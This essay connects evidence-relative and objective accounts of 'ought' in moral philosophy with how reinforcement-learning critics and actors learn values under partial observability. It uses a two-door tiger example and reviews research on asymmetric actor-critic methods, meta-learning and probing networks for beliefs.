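Parfit calls an act right in the evidence-relative sense when it would be right if the beliefs that the evidence supports were true. This gives a clear answer when the evidence supports a plain belief, such as "this switch turns on the light". It is less clear what belief the robot's evidence supports after one "left".

The robot's belief may be "the tiger is probably on the left". That belief is already true relative to what the robot has heard, so Parfit's wording fails here as it did in the miners case. Or 85% may be enough for the plain belief "the tiger is on the left". If that belief were true, opening the right-hand door would be the right act, but its expected value on the evidence is −6.5. With a stricter threshold for belief, the same problem would arise at higher stakes. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 points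 instead of 100, even a probability of 0.970 would be too low to justify opening the right-hand door.

Using expected value, we don't have to choose a belief. When the evidence makes one state certain, that state gets all the weight, and the result is the same as under Parfit's definition. So expected value extends it to cases that his wording doesn't fit well, at least where only outcomes matter.

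Kiesewetter raises another objection to Parfit's conditional in his paper on Parfit's view of normativity. An agent need not care what she would have reason to do if a stranger's beliefs were true, so something other than the "if" must explain why it matters what she would have reason to do if her own beliefs were true. The same applies to expected values. A stranger's probabilities yield a well-formed average, but the robot has no reason to act on it unless those probabilities have some connection to its own evidence.

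Expected value is also only one of the rules an agent can apply to its evidence. The rule "avoid the worst possible outcome" uses the evidence only to determine which states are possible. After two sounds from the left, an agent following this rule still leaves, because there is a 3% chance of losing 100 points. Muñoz and Spencer assume that agents are risk-neutral and cite Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) for the alternative. A rule of Buchak's type starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r(p)$ of the probability $p$ of doing at least that well. The result is expected value if $r(p) = p$, while $r(p) = p^2$ gives less weight to improvements that are not certain.

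From an even prior, the plan of listening twice and opening a door if the sounds agree can end in three ways. The agent finds the tiger (−102 in total, probability 0.0225), leaves (−2, probability 0.255) or finds the safe door (8, probability 0.7225). Expected value gives 2.975. With $r(p) = p^2$ the plan is worth

$$-102 + 100 \times 0.9775^2 + 10 \times 0.7225^2 \approx -1.2$$

so the cautious agent leaves without listening at all. It has the same evidence and the same belief state as an agent that listens, and its choice is evidence-relative too. *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, a book by Martin Peterson, takes yet another line and treats risk as one of several separate dimensions of an act's moral standing, an approach that Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, find unsatisfactory. A POMDP's value function has risk neutrality built in, unless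 the designer writes an aversion to risk into the rewards. "Evidence-relative" describes where its probabilities come from, and "expected value" describes what it does with them.

### Does "ought" depend on the facts?

One could accept all of this and still deny that the evidence-relative average determines what anyone ought to do. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not she can know them. On this view, the robot ought to open the safe door. Perspectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs or her evidence.

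Parfit's separate senses of "ought" would let both sides be right, but neither side has to accept this resolution. Kiesewetter argues that a person deciding what to do needs a single answer, because she can't rationally intend both to do something and not to do it. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues similarly on behalf of the objectivists that a conscientious person who wonders whether an act would be wrong is asking one question, and that the dispute is about what the answer depends on.

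Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case is the standard argument against objectivism. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously give A. But objectivism implies that she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure.

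Objectivists usually reply by separating wrongdoing from blame. In Graham's example, Chen could turn on a light to help someone look for a wallet. All her evidence suggests that this is harmless, but flipping the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch is wrong but that Chen would be blameless for doing it, much as someone is blameless for taking a stranger's identical jacket by mistake. On this view, she would even deserve blame for not flipping it.

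This may be enough for Chen, who doesn't know that anything is wrong. It is less convincing for Jill, who knows that A is not the drug an objectivist would tell her to give. Kiesewetter adds a premise that most philosophers accept, that a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. A rational objectivist in Jill's place would then have to intend not to give A, and so take a 50% risk of killing a man to cure his rash. Graham doubts that moral theories must in general guide action, and asks what it means for a theory to be usable, and by whom. But Jill's problem doesn't depend on the answers, because objectivism does guide her, only to the wrong choice.

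Muñoz and Spencer make the problem worse with a variation on the miners case. If the rescuer objectively ought to block the shaft that holds the miners, then she objectively ought to block *a* shaft, just as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The rescuer knows for certain that she objectively ought to block a shaft, yet she should block neither. They conclude that she should be guided by her knowledge of how good each act would be in each possible situation, which is information used to calculate expected value.

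Judgments made in hindsight give mixed support to both sides, a tension that Andrić (2013) leaves unresolved in *The Case of the Miners*. Andrić observes that if the rescuers block neither shaft and then learn where the miners were, they will still think they did the right thing. Oedipus, however, thinks afterwards that he acted wrongly, even though he had good evidence that he was *not* killing his father or marrying his mother.

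W. D. Ross changed his mind about this question. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) traces the change with the example of a borrower who has promised to return a book by Friday. In 1930 Ross held that the borrower does his duty if and only if the book arrives, however carelessly he packed it. By 1939, after reading H. A. Prichard, he held that the duty is to try. Zimmerman rejects both answers and says the borrower ought to do whatever gives the best prospect of the book's arriving. In reinforcement learning terms, Ross at first judged the borrower by the realised return, while Zimmerman judges him by something much closer to its expected value. Zimmerman (2006) also defends a refined expected-value view of obligation, but concedes that it may not give a very helpful answer to someone who asks what she ought to do when she doesn't know what she ought to do.

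### Advice and new evidence

Objectivists have better arguments than the appeal to hindsight. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This is plainly good advice. Yet if what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence, and her evidence favours A, the colleague seems to have said something false. Thomson concluded that an adviser's job is to find out the facts, not what the person asking believes.

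One perspectivist reply is that the colleague's remark becomes true once Jill has heard it, much as "You want to go left at the light" anticipates what a driver will want. Kiesewetter objects that this implies the advice was false when the colleague gave it. He proposes instead that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts. By then the colleague will have told her about C, so the advice is literally true from the start.

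The proposal also has consequences for cases where Jill doesn't hear her colleague's advice or doesn't trust it. If she can't hear him, or hears him but has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because her evidence now supports C even though she is failing to use it. These verdicts seem right, and they also apply to the robot and its designer. A designer who can't reach the robot may regret that it opens the door, but can't fault it for doing so on the evidence it has.

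A harder problem for the evidence-relative view is to explain why gathering new evidence helps someone find out what she ought to do. Suppose Jill has until tomorrow to decide and could spend the night reading in the library. If what she ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she has then, there will be a correct answer even if she does nothing tonight or destroys some of her evidence, so it is unclear why reading would help her find out what she ought to do. An objectivist avoids this problem, since reading brings her closer to the facts.

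Kiesewetter answers that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she *would* have if she looked for it as she ought to from now on. This need not be the best evidence she could get. If a former colleague has discovered the cure but Jill has no reason to phone him, his discovery doesn't count. This view threatens a regress, since how she ought to look also depends on her evidence. The regress stops at the present, because what she ought to do now depends only on the evidence she has now.

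He derives this view from the idea of an optimal strategy, in which the agent does, at every later time, what she ought to do on the evidence she has then. An optimal policy over belief states has the same structure. The robot listens because of its present belief, and after each sound it does what is best given its new one. But if the robot would in fact hear "left" twice, Kiesewetter's view implies that it already ought to open the right-hand door at the end, although it can't yet know this. The value function instead averages over the sounds the robot might hear, and its policy specifies an act for each.

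This still doesn't explain why someone else should share evidence with the agent, when the agent would have had a correct answer without it. Here Kiesewetter stops appealing to "ought" and argues that people who deliberate want good outcomes as well as correct answers, and that better information helps them get good outcomes. For the robot, we can calculate how much this helps. If the designer can tell the robot about the keeper's habit before it starts listening, the best plan is now to leave if the first sound comes from the left, and to listen again only if it comes from the right, opening the left-hand door if the second sound also comes from the right. On the designer's evidence, this plan is worth 3.62, while the plan the robot would otherwise follow is worth 2.975.

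## What a learned value is conditioned on and averaged over

Many reinforcement learning agents have no model to plan with and learn their values from experience. The part that learns them is the critic, usually a neural network, which is trained to predict returns as accurately as it can. In an actor-critic method, the critic's estimates guide changes to the agent's policy, called the actor.

A critic learns an average of the returns that occurred in training. Which average it learns depends on the input it receives and on how often each situation came up.

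### Squared error and the average return

Take a critic that receives an input $x$ and outputs an estimate $v$. Each moment in training also has a return $G$. Training tries to make the average of $(G-v)^2$ as small as possible. Among all the moments with the same input, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(G-v)^2 \mid x\big] = \text{Var}_{\text{train}}(G \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[G \mid x] - v\big)^2$$

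The first term measures how much the returns differ among themselves, and the choice of $v$ can't change it. The second term is zero exactly when $v$ equals the mean return. So if the critic has enough capacity to give every input its own estimate, and enough data, it converges on

$$v^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[G \mid x]$$

This result depends on squaring the error. A critic trained on absolute error would learn the median return instead. In the two-door case, an agent that has heard "left" twice and opens the right-hand door has a mean return of 6.678 but a median return of 10, because the tiger is behind that door only 3% of the time.

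Splitting the mean by hidden state $s$ shows how the result relates to belief-state values:

$$v^*(x) = \sum_s P_{\text{train}}(s \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[G \mid x, s]$$

This is a weighted average over states, like the value of a belief state, but each state $s$ is weighted by how often the world was in $s$ among the training moments with input $x$. For the learned value to be evidence-relative, $x$ has to contain the agent's evidence and these frequencies have to match the probabilities that evidence supports, and a critic can meet either condition without meeting the other.

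### Four inputs in the two-door case

Suppose the agent follows the two-listen plan, opening a door only if the sounds agree. In training, the tiger is behind each door half the time. The critic estimates the return from the present moment on, so the penalties for earlier listens don't count.

A critic that receives the full history learns 3.975 after one "left", 6.678 after two, and 0 after "right" then "left". A critic that receives only the last sound can't separate these three situations. In a given episode, the agent hears "left" first with probability 0.5, "left" twice with probability 0.3725, and "right" then "left" with probability 0.1275. These numbers add up to 1, so there is on average one moment per episode at which the last sound was "left", and the critic learns

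$$0.5 \times 3.975 + 0.3725 \times 6.678 + 0.1275 \times 0 = 4.475$$

This average is correct for the critic's input but wrong for all three histories. Researchers use the term aliasing for cases where situations with different values share an input. The last-sound critic is like a doctor who reads only the last page of a patient's file. Her estimate may be correct on average for patients with that last page, but wrong for this patient given the full file.

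A critic could also receive only the tiger's location. The agent acts three times in each episode. With the tiger on the left, the average return is 2.975 before the first listen, 3.975 after it and 4.975 after the second. The critic's input is again the same all three times, so if each counts equally, it learns the mean of the three returns, 3.975. By symmetry, it learns the same value for a tiger on the right.

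| What the agent has heard | Critic receives full history | Last sound only | Tiger's location only | History and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.975 | 2.975 | 3.975 | 2.975 wherever the tiger is |
| left | 3.975 | 4.475 | 3.975 | 7.5 if it is on the left, −16 if on the right |
| left, left | 6.678 | 4.475 | 3.975 | 10 if it is on the left, −100 if on the right |
| right, left | 0 | 4.475 | 3.975 | 0 wherever the tiger is |

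The critic given only the tiger's location learns the least informative values, because the return also depends on what the agent will do, and the agent acts on what it has heard. The tiger's location isn't enough to predict whether the agent is about to open the safe door, open the wrong one or leave.

### Why the state alone is not enough

Designers can train a critic on the state because a simulator provides it and the agent uses the critic only during training. This gives the critic information that the actor will never have. Researchers call such methods asymmetric. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) showed that the common version, in which the critic receives only the state, has two faults.

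Their first theorem is that a state value that doesn't depend on time is generally ill-defined for an agent with memory. To calculate the value of state $s$, one needs the probability that the agent takes each action there. The agent chooses by its history, so this probability is a sum over histories:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

The state carries no information about how long the episode has lasted, so the sum has to cover histories of every length. That leaves $\Pr(h \mid s)$ without a clear meaning. We can define the probability of a five-step history given that the world is in $s$ at step five, but we can't define a history without a time step, because histories of different lengths belong to different sets and don't converge to a limit as time goes on.

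Baisero and Amato conclude that a state critic's target will keep shifting no matter how long training lasts. This seems too strong if the policy is fixed and training always draws moments from episodes in the same way, because the squared-error argument then gives the critic a definite target. But that target depends on how training draws the moments. In the two-door case, if training drew the moment after the second listen twice as often as each of the other two, the state critic would learn 4.225 instead of 3.975, even with the same environment and policy.

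The other theorem is that even a well-defined state value is generally biased, meaning that its average over the agent's possible states can differ from the value of the agent's history. The proof uses two histories that lead to the same belief state but after which the policy acts differently, so the histories have different values. Because the beliefs are the same, the average state value is the same for both histories and can't equal both of their values.

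The two-door case shows that the bias can remain under an optimal policy, even though such a policy has no need to act differently on the same belief. If the critic receives the number of listens used as well as the tiger's location, the state value is well-defined. When the agent follows the best plan, this value after two listens is 4.975 for either location, so its average is 4.975 under any belief. But the history is worth 6.678 if both sounds came from the left and 0 if they disagreed. Baisero and Amato consider values with a time index in an appendix and leave open whether they are unbiased, and this example shows that they are not unbiased in general.

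Memory isn't essential to the bias. In a small example from the same paper, the state is "good" or "bad" with equal probability and never changes. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it chooses the action "good", and its policy is to copy its latest observation. In the good state it earns 1 at every step, and in the bad state 1/2 on average. After one observation of "good", the probability of the good state is 2/3, so the averaged state value is

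$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

But the agent has just observed "good", so it is certain to earn 1 at this step, and it earns 5/6 on average at each later step. The history is therefore worth 1/6 more than the averaged state values, whatever the discount factor. The value of the bad state averages over everything the agent might have just observed there, including observations that its history rules out.

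State values are well-defined and unbiased in one case, when each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the agent acts on its latest observation. Baisero and Amato point out that an early robotics experiment with state critics was close to this case, since the camera images showed virtually the whole workspace. Such a problem is an MDP whose state is observed as an image.

### Adding the state to the history

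The remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. The history fixes how the agent will behave from now on, and the state fixes how the environment will respond. Baisero and Amato prove that the resulting values average to the history value:

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, V^\pi(h,s)$$

The proof needs only the rule that an average can be taken in two stages, first within each state and then across states. After two "left"s in the two-door case, the values in the two states are 10 and −100, and their weighted average is $0.970 \times 10 - 0.030 \times 100 = 6.7$, or 6.678 with unrounded probabilities.

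Unlike an average of fully informed values, this average doesn't overestimate the value of the history, because only the critic is given the state and the agent's plan can't depend on it. So $V^\pi(h,s)$ is not quite a fact-relative value either. After "right" then "left" it is 0, because the agent will leave, though someone who knew where the tiger was could earn 10.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any extra signal that depends on the state, such as a second camera's view or the action a fully informed expert would take. The values given both the history and the signal again average to the value given the history alone. The paper proves that the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the actor, stays the same on average for every such signal.

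The extra information helps even though the average is the same, perhaps partly because it makes the critic's target less noisy. Ebi and colleagues point out that the variance of the return given the history and the signal is, on average, no greater than its variance given the history alone. After two "left"s, the returns from opening the right-hand door have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Given the tiger's location as well, they don't vary, so a few examples would be enough to learn them.

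Baisero and Amato doubt that the state's information explains why it helps, since the policy gradient requires only the history value. They conjecture that the state acts as a rough summary of the history, and that any other state drawn from the agent's belief would work as well. Such a state could replace the true one as an input to a trained critic without changing the critic's average output. It is hard to see how it could replace the true state during training. Given the history, a randomly drawn state is unrelated to the return that follows, so the critic would do best to ignore it.

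A third account concerns memory. Real agents compress their history into an internal state, and two histories with different beliefs may end up in the same internal state. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, derive upper bounds on the critic's error with and without access to the environment's state. The bound without access has an extra term, which grows with the distance between the belief given the full history and the belief given only the internal state. Access to the environment's state removes this term, though they note that another error, in estimating the policy gradient, may get larger. Their analysis covers linear critics and a fixed memory. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reports that a detailed theoretical justification is still missing for methods that give the extra information to a learned world model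 instead of a critic.

The practical difference can be large. Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each. In one task, Heaven-Hell, the agent comes to a fork with a good exit on one side and a bad exit on the other, and can find out which is which only by first visiting a priest elsewhere. Only agents whose critic received both history and state learned to solve it. A state-only critic gave the same value at the fork whether or not the agent had visited the priest, so the agent had no reason to go there. State-only critics also failed or learned poorly on most of the other tasks, although on Car-Flag one did as well as a critic with both inputs.

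### Training frequencies act as the prior

With the full history as input, the weights $P_{\text{train}}(s \mid h)$ are the frequencies of each state among the training episodes with history $h$. Suppose an agent that always listens twice trains on 20,000 episodes, with the tiger on the left in 10,000 of them. It will hear "left" twice in about 7,225 of those and in about 225 of the others. So among the 7,450 episodes with two "left"s, the tiger is on the left in 97%, and the critic learns a value of 6.678 for opening the right-hand door.

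Now suppose the tiger is on the left in only 4,000 of the 20,000 episodes. The agent hears "left" twice in about 2,890 of these and in about 360 of the other 16,000. The tiger is therefore on the left in 88.9% of the episodes with those two sounds, and the critic learns −2.2 for the same action after them. The results in the two cases match what Bayes' rule gives for priors of 0.5 and 0.2. The critic gets them without being given a prior or applying the rule, because it averages returns over episodes that already occur in the proportions the rule requires.

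The general case needs one more step, because the agent's own choices also affect which histories occur. Write the history as actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ and observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, let $h_{k-1}$ be the record before action $a_k$, and suppose that the hidden state stays the same. Then

$$P_{\text{train}}(s, h) = P_{\text{train}}(s)\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid s, a_k)$$

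To get the probability of $s$ given $h$, divide by the sum of this expression over all states. The policy's action probabilities depend on the history and not on the state, so they are the same in every term and cancel:

$$P_{\text{train}}(s \mid h) = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(s)\, \prod_k P(o_k \mid s, a_k)}{\sum_{s'} P_{\text{train}}(s')\, \prod_k P(o_k \mid s', a_k)}$$

This leaves the training frequency of the state multiplied by the likelihood of the observations. (If the state can change, the same cancellation works for whole sequences of states.) A trained value therefore depends on the agent's own observations through the likelihood, and on training frequencies, which act as the prior. How often the agent listened or left during training has no effect on the weights, provided each history came up often enough to learn from. The policy still affects the value, because the return depends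 on the agent's actions after the history.

With a single observation as input, the cancellation fails. Many histories end in the same observation, so the probability of the state given that observation involves a sum over all of them, and the policy's action probabilities weight the terms differently. Consider three agents that start from an even prior, and all the moments at which the last sound was "left":

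| When the agent listens a second time | Share of these moments with the tiger on the left |
|---|---|
| only if the first sound was "right" | 78% |
| always | 85% |
| only if the first sound was "left" | 90% |

All three rows have the same prior, microphone and input, and only the agents' habits differ. A critic with such an input learns an average that partly reflects the agent's past behavior, which is hard to describe as evidence about the tiger.

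Even a full history isn't enough if the training actions came from someone who could see the state. Suppose the training episodes come from a demonstrator who sees the tiger and listens again only when the first sound was wrong. Whenever a second listen follows "left", the tiger is then on the right. A critic trained on these episodes would treat the choice to listen again as proof of the tiger's location, although an agent that makes this choice itself learns nothing from it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, avoid the problem by having the agent choose its own actions in training. Because it doesn't know the hidden facts when it chooses, only the observations should change its probabilities.

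### Learning over many tasks

Ortega and colleagues make the general argument for agents that train on many tasks. In memory-based meta-learning, training repeats a short cycle. It draws a task $\theta$ from a distribution $P(\theta)$, resets the network's memory, lets the network work on the task for a while, and then adjusts its weights to reduce its loss. The network never receives a label for the task. Averaged over many cycles, training reduces

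$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, \ell(\pi; \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of events and $\ell$ is the loss of strategy $\pi$ on that sequence. In Bayesian decision theory, this is the quantity that an agent with prior $P(\theta)$ should minimise. So a network that comes close to the minimum must act much as a Bayesian agent would whose prior is the task distribution. It can do this with fixed weights, since its memory carries what it has observed so far.

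Their example is a network that predicts the tosses of coins with unknown biases. If all biases are equally common in training, the best estimate of the probability of heads after $n$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, so after three heads in a row it is 0.8. This estimate depends on the training coins because they determine the network's prior over biases. After the same three heads, the best estimate would be 0.5 if every training coin were fair, and about 0.94 if half were fair and half had two heads.

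To make decisions, the network can learn the expected sum of future rewards for each action. These values are harder to learn because they depend on the best policy, which isn't known in advance. Ortega and colleagues therefore start with nearly random actions and gradually favour those with higher estimated values.

Designers often choose $P(\theta)$ rather than estimate how common the tasks are. They may include rare emergencies far more often than they occur, so that the agent gets enough practice. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the task frequencies according to the agent's performance to make it sensitive to risk. An agent trained this way values its situation as if the altered frequencies were true, which can be what the designer wants but is a drawback where those frequencies are wrong.

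Frequencies that nobody chose can have the same effect. Ortega and colleagues show that a single long stream of data can work like a collection of tasks. An agent whose memory has finitely many states must return to at least one of them again and again, and each return in effect starts a new task. They warn that designers can't easily control what an agent learns this way.

### Where actual training falls short

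The argument gives the limit that an ideal learner would reach. For prediction, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the network must be able to represent the Bayesian solution and that training must fully converge. Experiments such as those in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) suggest that networks can come close on small problems.

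Many critics don't train on complete returns. In temporal-difference learning, the target is the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next moment, a practice called bootstrapping. With the full history as input this makes no difference in the limit, but with an aliased input it does. Let $v$ be the estimate of the last-sound critic, which is the same for "left" and "right" by symmetry. Half the moments it sees come after the first sound, where the target is $-1 + v$. The other half come after the second, where the average return is 4.975. So

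$$v = 0.5\,(-1 + v) + 0.5 \times 4.975$$

which gives $v = 3.975$, whereas the same critic trained on complete returns learns 4.475. The bootstrapped critic goes wrong about how many listens are still to come. It can't tell a first sound from a second, so after every sound its targets imply an even chance of another listen, then an even chance of one more, and so on without end. That makes one further listen on average, while the true average is half a listen.

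*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) uses this gap to detect hidden state. The parameter λ controls how far a critic relies on complete returns rather than on its own estimates. If the observations reveal the full state, all settings of λ lead to the same values, so a difference between the values is a sign that part of the state is hidden. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had already complained, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, that all of the theory of reinforcement learning was limited to MDPs, while in many real tasks part of the state is hidden.

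Exploration also changes the learned value, because the returns come from the policy the agent followed in training, including its mistakes. Suppose that after two "left"s the agent usually opens the right-hand door, but 10% of the time it chooses at random between opening the left door, opening the right door and leaving. The random choice is worth −30 on average, so the critic learns a value of about 3.0 for a history that would be worth 6.678 without the random choices. Too little exploration is also a problem, because an agent that always leaves at once never hears a sound, and its critic gets no data about histories with sounds. Its estimates for those histories depend on how the network generalises, which Ortega and colleagues mention as a particular worry for histories longer than any in training.

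Finite capacity can bring back problems that a full history was supposed to solve. If a recurrent network has lost the first sound by the time the second arrives, its values are those of a last-sound critic, even though its input included both sounds. The agent's past habits then affect the weights again. A network that can't fit every history will also make errors on some of them. Training counts each error as often as its history occurs, so the estimates will tend to be worst for rare histories, even if a great deal depends on them.

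### The critic and the deployed policy

Most actor-critic agents don't use their critic after training. Baisero and Amato describe the critic as a training construct that the agent doesn't need in order to operate. The deployed actor receives a history and returns action probabilities, so there may be no value estimate to examine, and any claim about the agent's "values" has to be based on its choices.

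An agent's choices can reflect an average that no part of the agent calculated. A critic that receives both history and state gives 10 or −100 for opening the right-hand door after two "left"s, depending on where the tiger is. But the actor receives only the history, so all the training episodes with two "left"s affect the same action probabilities. About 97% of them favour opening the door, and the other 3% count heavily against it. Together they have the same effect as a value of 6.678, so the actor learns to open the door. If the tiger were on the left in a fifth of the training episodes, the combined value would be −2.2 and the actor would learn to leave. The training frequencies therefore shape the actor's behaviour even though the critic receives the tiger's location.

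An agent's behaviour only roughly constrains the values it could have learned. An agent that opens the right-hand door after two "left"s acts as if the probability that the tiger is on the left were above 0.909. The two-listen plan is best for any prior between about 0.27 and 0.73, so an agent that follows it could have trained with the tiger on the left 30% or 70% of the time. Its critic would have learned a value of 2.5 for opening the door in the first case and 8.6 in the second. The behaviour might also come from imperfect training and not be the best response to any prior.

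Some agents keep their value estimates. An agent trained by Q-learning, for example, estimates a value for each action and takes the action with the highest one, so its choices follow directly from its estimates. But those choices depend only on the order of the estimates. Adding five points to every action's estimated value after a given history would make accurate estimates wrong without changing the agent's behaviour.

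## Whether recurrent and transformer agents track beliefs

In theory, training over many tasks pushes a network towards acting like a Bayesian agent whose prior is the training distribution. Several groups of researchers have checked how close real networks come. They often report that a network "tracks" or "represents" beliefs, which could mean any of four things:

- an observer can work out the belief from the network's memory;
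- the network uses the belief, so changing what its memory holds about the hidden state changes its output to match;
- the network updates the belief as Bayes' rule requires;
- the network's values or choices depend on the history only through the belief.

Some of these claims can be true of a network while others are false. Suppose a network in the two-door case stores the sounds it has heard, in order. An observer can calculate the belief from this record even if the network never does. Another network might store a probability and act on it, but treat the sounds as 65% accurate when they are 85% accurate. It then updates wrongly, reaching 0.775 instead of 0.970 after two "left"s from an even prior. Its choices can still depend on the history only through the correct belief, because any two histories that give the same correct belief also give the same wrong one.

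The accuracy of a belief decoder also doesn't show which prior the network acts on. Suppose a network keeps only the difference between its counts of "left" and "right", which is 2, 0 or −2 after two listens. With a prior of 0.5, the corresponding beliefs are 0.970, 0.5 and 0.030. With a prior of 0.2, they are 0.889, 0.2 and 0.008. An observer could build a perfect decoder for either set. The observer supplies the prior when calculating the beliefs that the decoder should output.

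### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Mikulik and colleagues trained a common type, the LSTM, on 14 kinds of task with known Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each 20-step episode began with a new coin or pair of machines drawn from a fixed prior.

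On the prediction tasks, the trained networks' probabilities were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones when compared at every step. The bandit comparison used total rewards, because a bandit can have several optimal policies, and the networks were again virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agent. Training runs that began with different random weights also converged on the same behaviour.

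Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the networks worked like the Bayesian agent internally, using the idea of simulation from computer science. The network and the Bayesian agent both update a memory state with each input. For a coin, the Bayesian agent's state is the number of heads and tails so far. One machine simulates another if a fixed function maps the other's states to its own, and the mapped states follow one another correctly and give the same outputs. The researchers trained small neural networks to map states in both directions, then measured the errors in the states and outputs.

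Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked well. The reverse translation was less reliable and sometimes produced states that gave noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because the network's memory keeps unnecessary detail. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. If the network's states after these sequences differ, no translation can turn the Bayesian agent's one state into both.

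The reverse translation is also a rough test of whether the network uses the belief. It sets the network's memory to a state built only from the Bayesian agent's counts, then checks how the network behaves. A network that used only the counts should pass, but these networks sometimes failed.

In the bandit tasks, another problem was that the memory states of trained networks were often no easier to translate than those of untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large network with random weights sends almost every history to a different memory state. The memory is then in effect a complete record of the inputs, from which a translator can calculate the counts. Similar states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too. The better evidence in this study is behavioural, and it covers only tasks drawn from the prior used in training.

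Mikulik and colleagues compared predictions, rewards and memory states, but not value estimates. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst used Q-learning to train five types of recurrent network to estimate the value of every action from the history. During training, they measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief, which is how much knowing the memory reduces uncertainty about the belief, in bits.

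One of their tasks is the T-maze. The agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and has to remember this until it reaches the junction. Finding the treasure earns 4, and bumping into a wall costs 0.1. In a second task, the agent crosses a mountain while observing only a noisy measure of its altitude. Networks with more information about the belief generally earned higher returns:

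| Task | Linear correlation between information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, with 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain, known starting direction | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown starting direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The highest correlation comes from a maze where every move succeeds, so an agent that remembers its first observation and its moves knows exactly where it is and where the treasure is. This result therefore concerns memory for facts more than the weighing of probabilities. With random moves, the agent becomes unsure of its position and the linear correlation drops to 0.55. Return and information both rise during training, which would produce some correlation on its own. But at the same stage of training, the types of network that learned the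 task best also tended to hold more information.

The total number of bits can be misleading too. The shorter maze has 102 states, 51 positions with two possible treasure locations each. Identifying the state exactly takes $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 specify the position. A network could reach 5.67 bits and still hold no information about where the treasure is. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, so they must have kept most of the one bit that determines which way to turn.

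Mutual information has the weakness that the reservoir effect exposed, because the belief is a function of the history and a complete record of the history would therefore get the highest possible score. Another experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues partly addresses this problem by adding hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that simply recorded everything would not have lost information about the irrelevant variables.

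The networks thus seem to keep the part of the belief that matters for value. This supports the claim that their values depend on the history through the belief, but only indirectly, because Lambrechts and colleagues did not compare a network's values for different histories with the same belief or alter its memory to see whether the values changed.

The network's own policy produced the histories in these experiments, so Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement with policies that chose some or all of their actions at random. The network's information about the belief still rose during training, even when all actions were random, though it was lower when more actions were random. They suggest that it rose because the network had explored during training and so learned from varied histories, and because estimating the value of every action takes more information than picking the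 best one. The test provides no evidence about a changed prior, because it changes which histories the agent meets but not how often each hidden state occurs at the start.

### Transformers that predict the next token

A transformer processes a sequence in layers, and each layer adds its results to a separate list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. It has no single memory that it passes from step to step. Researchers look for beliefs in the residual stream with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe can only form weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the quantity is present in a simple form. A nonlinear probe may do some of the calculation itself.

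Probing can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, so researchers test this with patching. They replace some of the network's activations with those it would have had after a different history, and check whether the output changes as it should.

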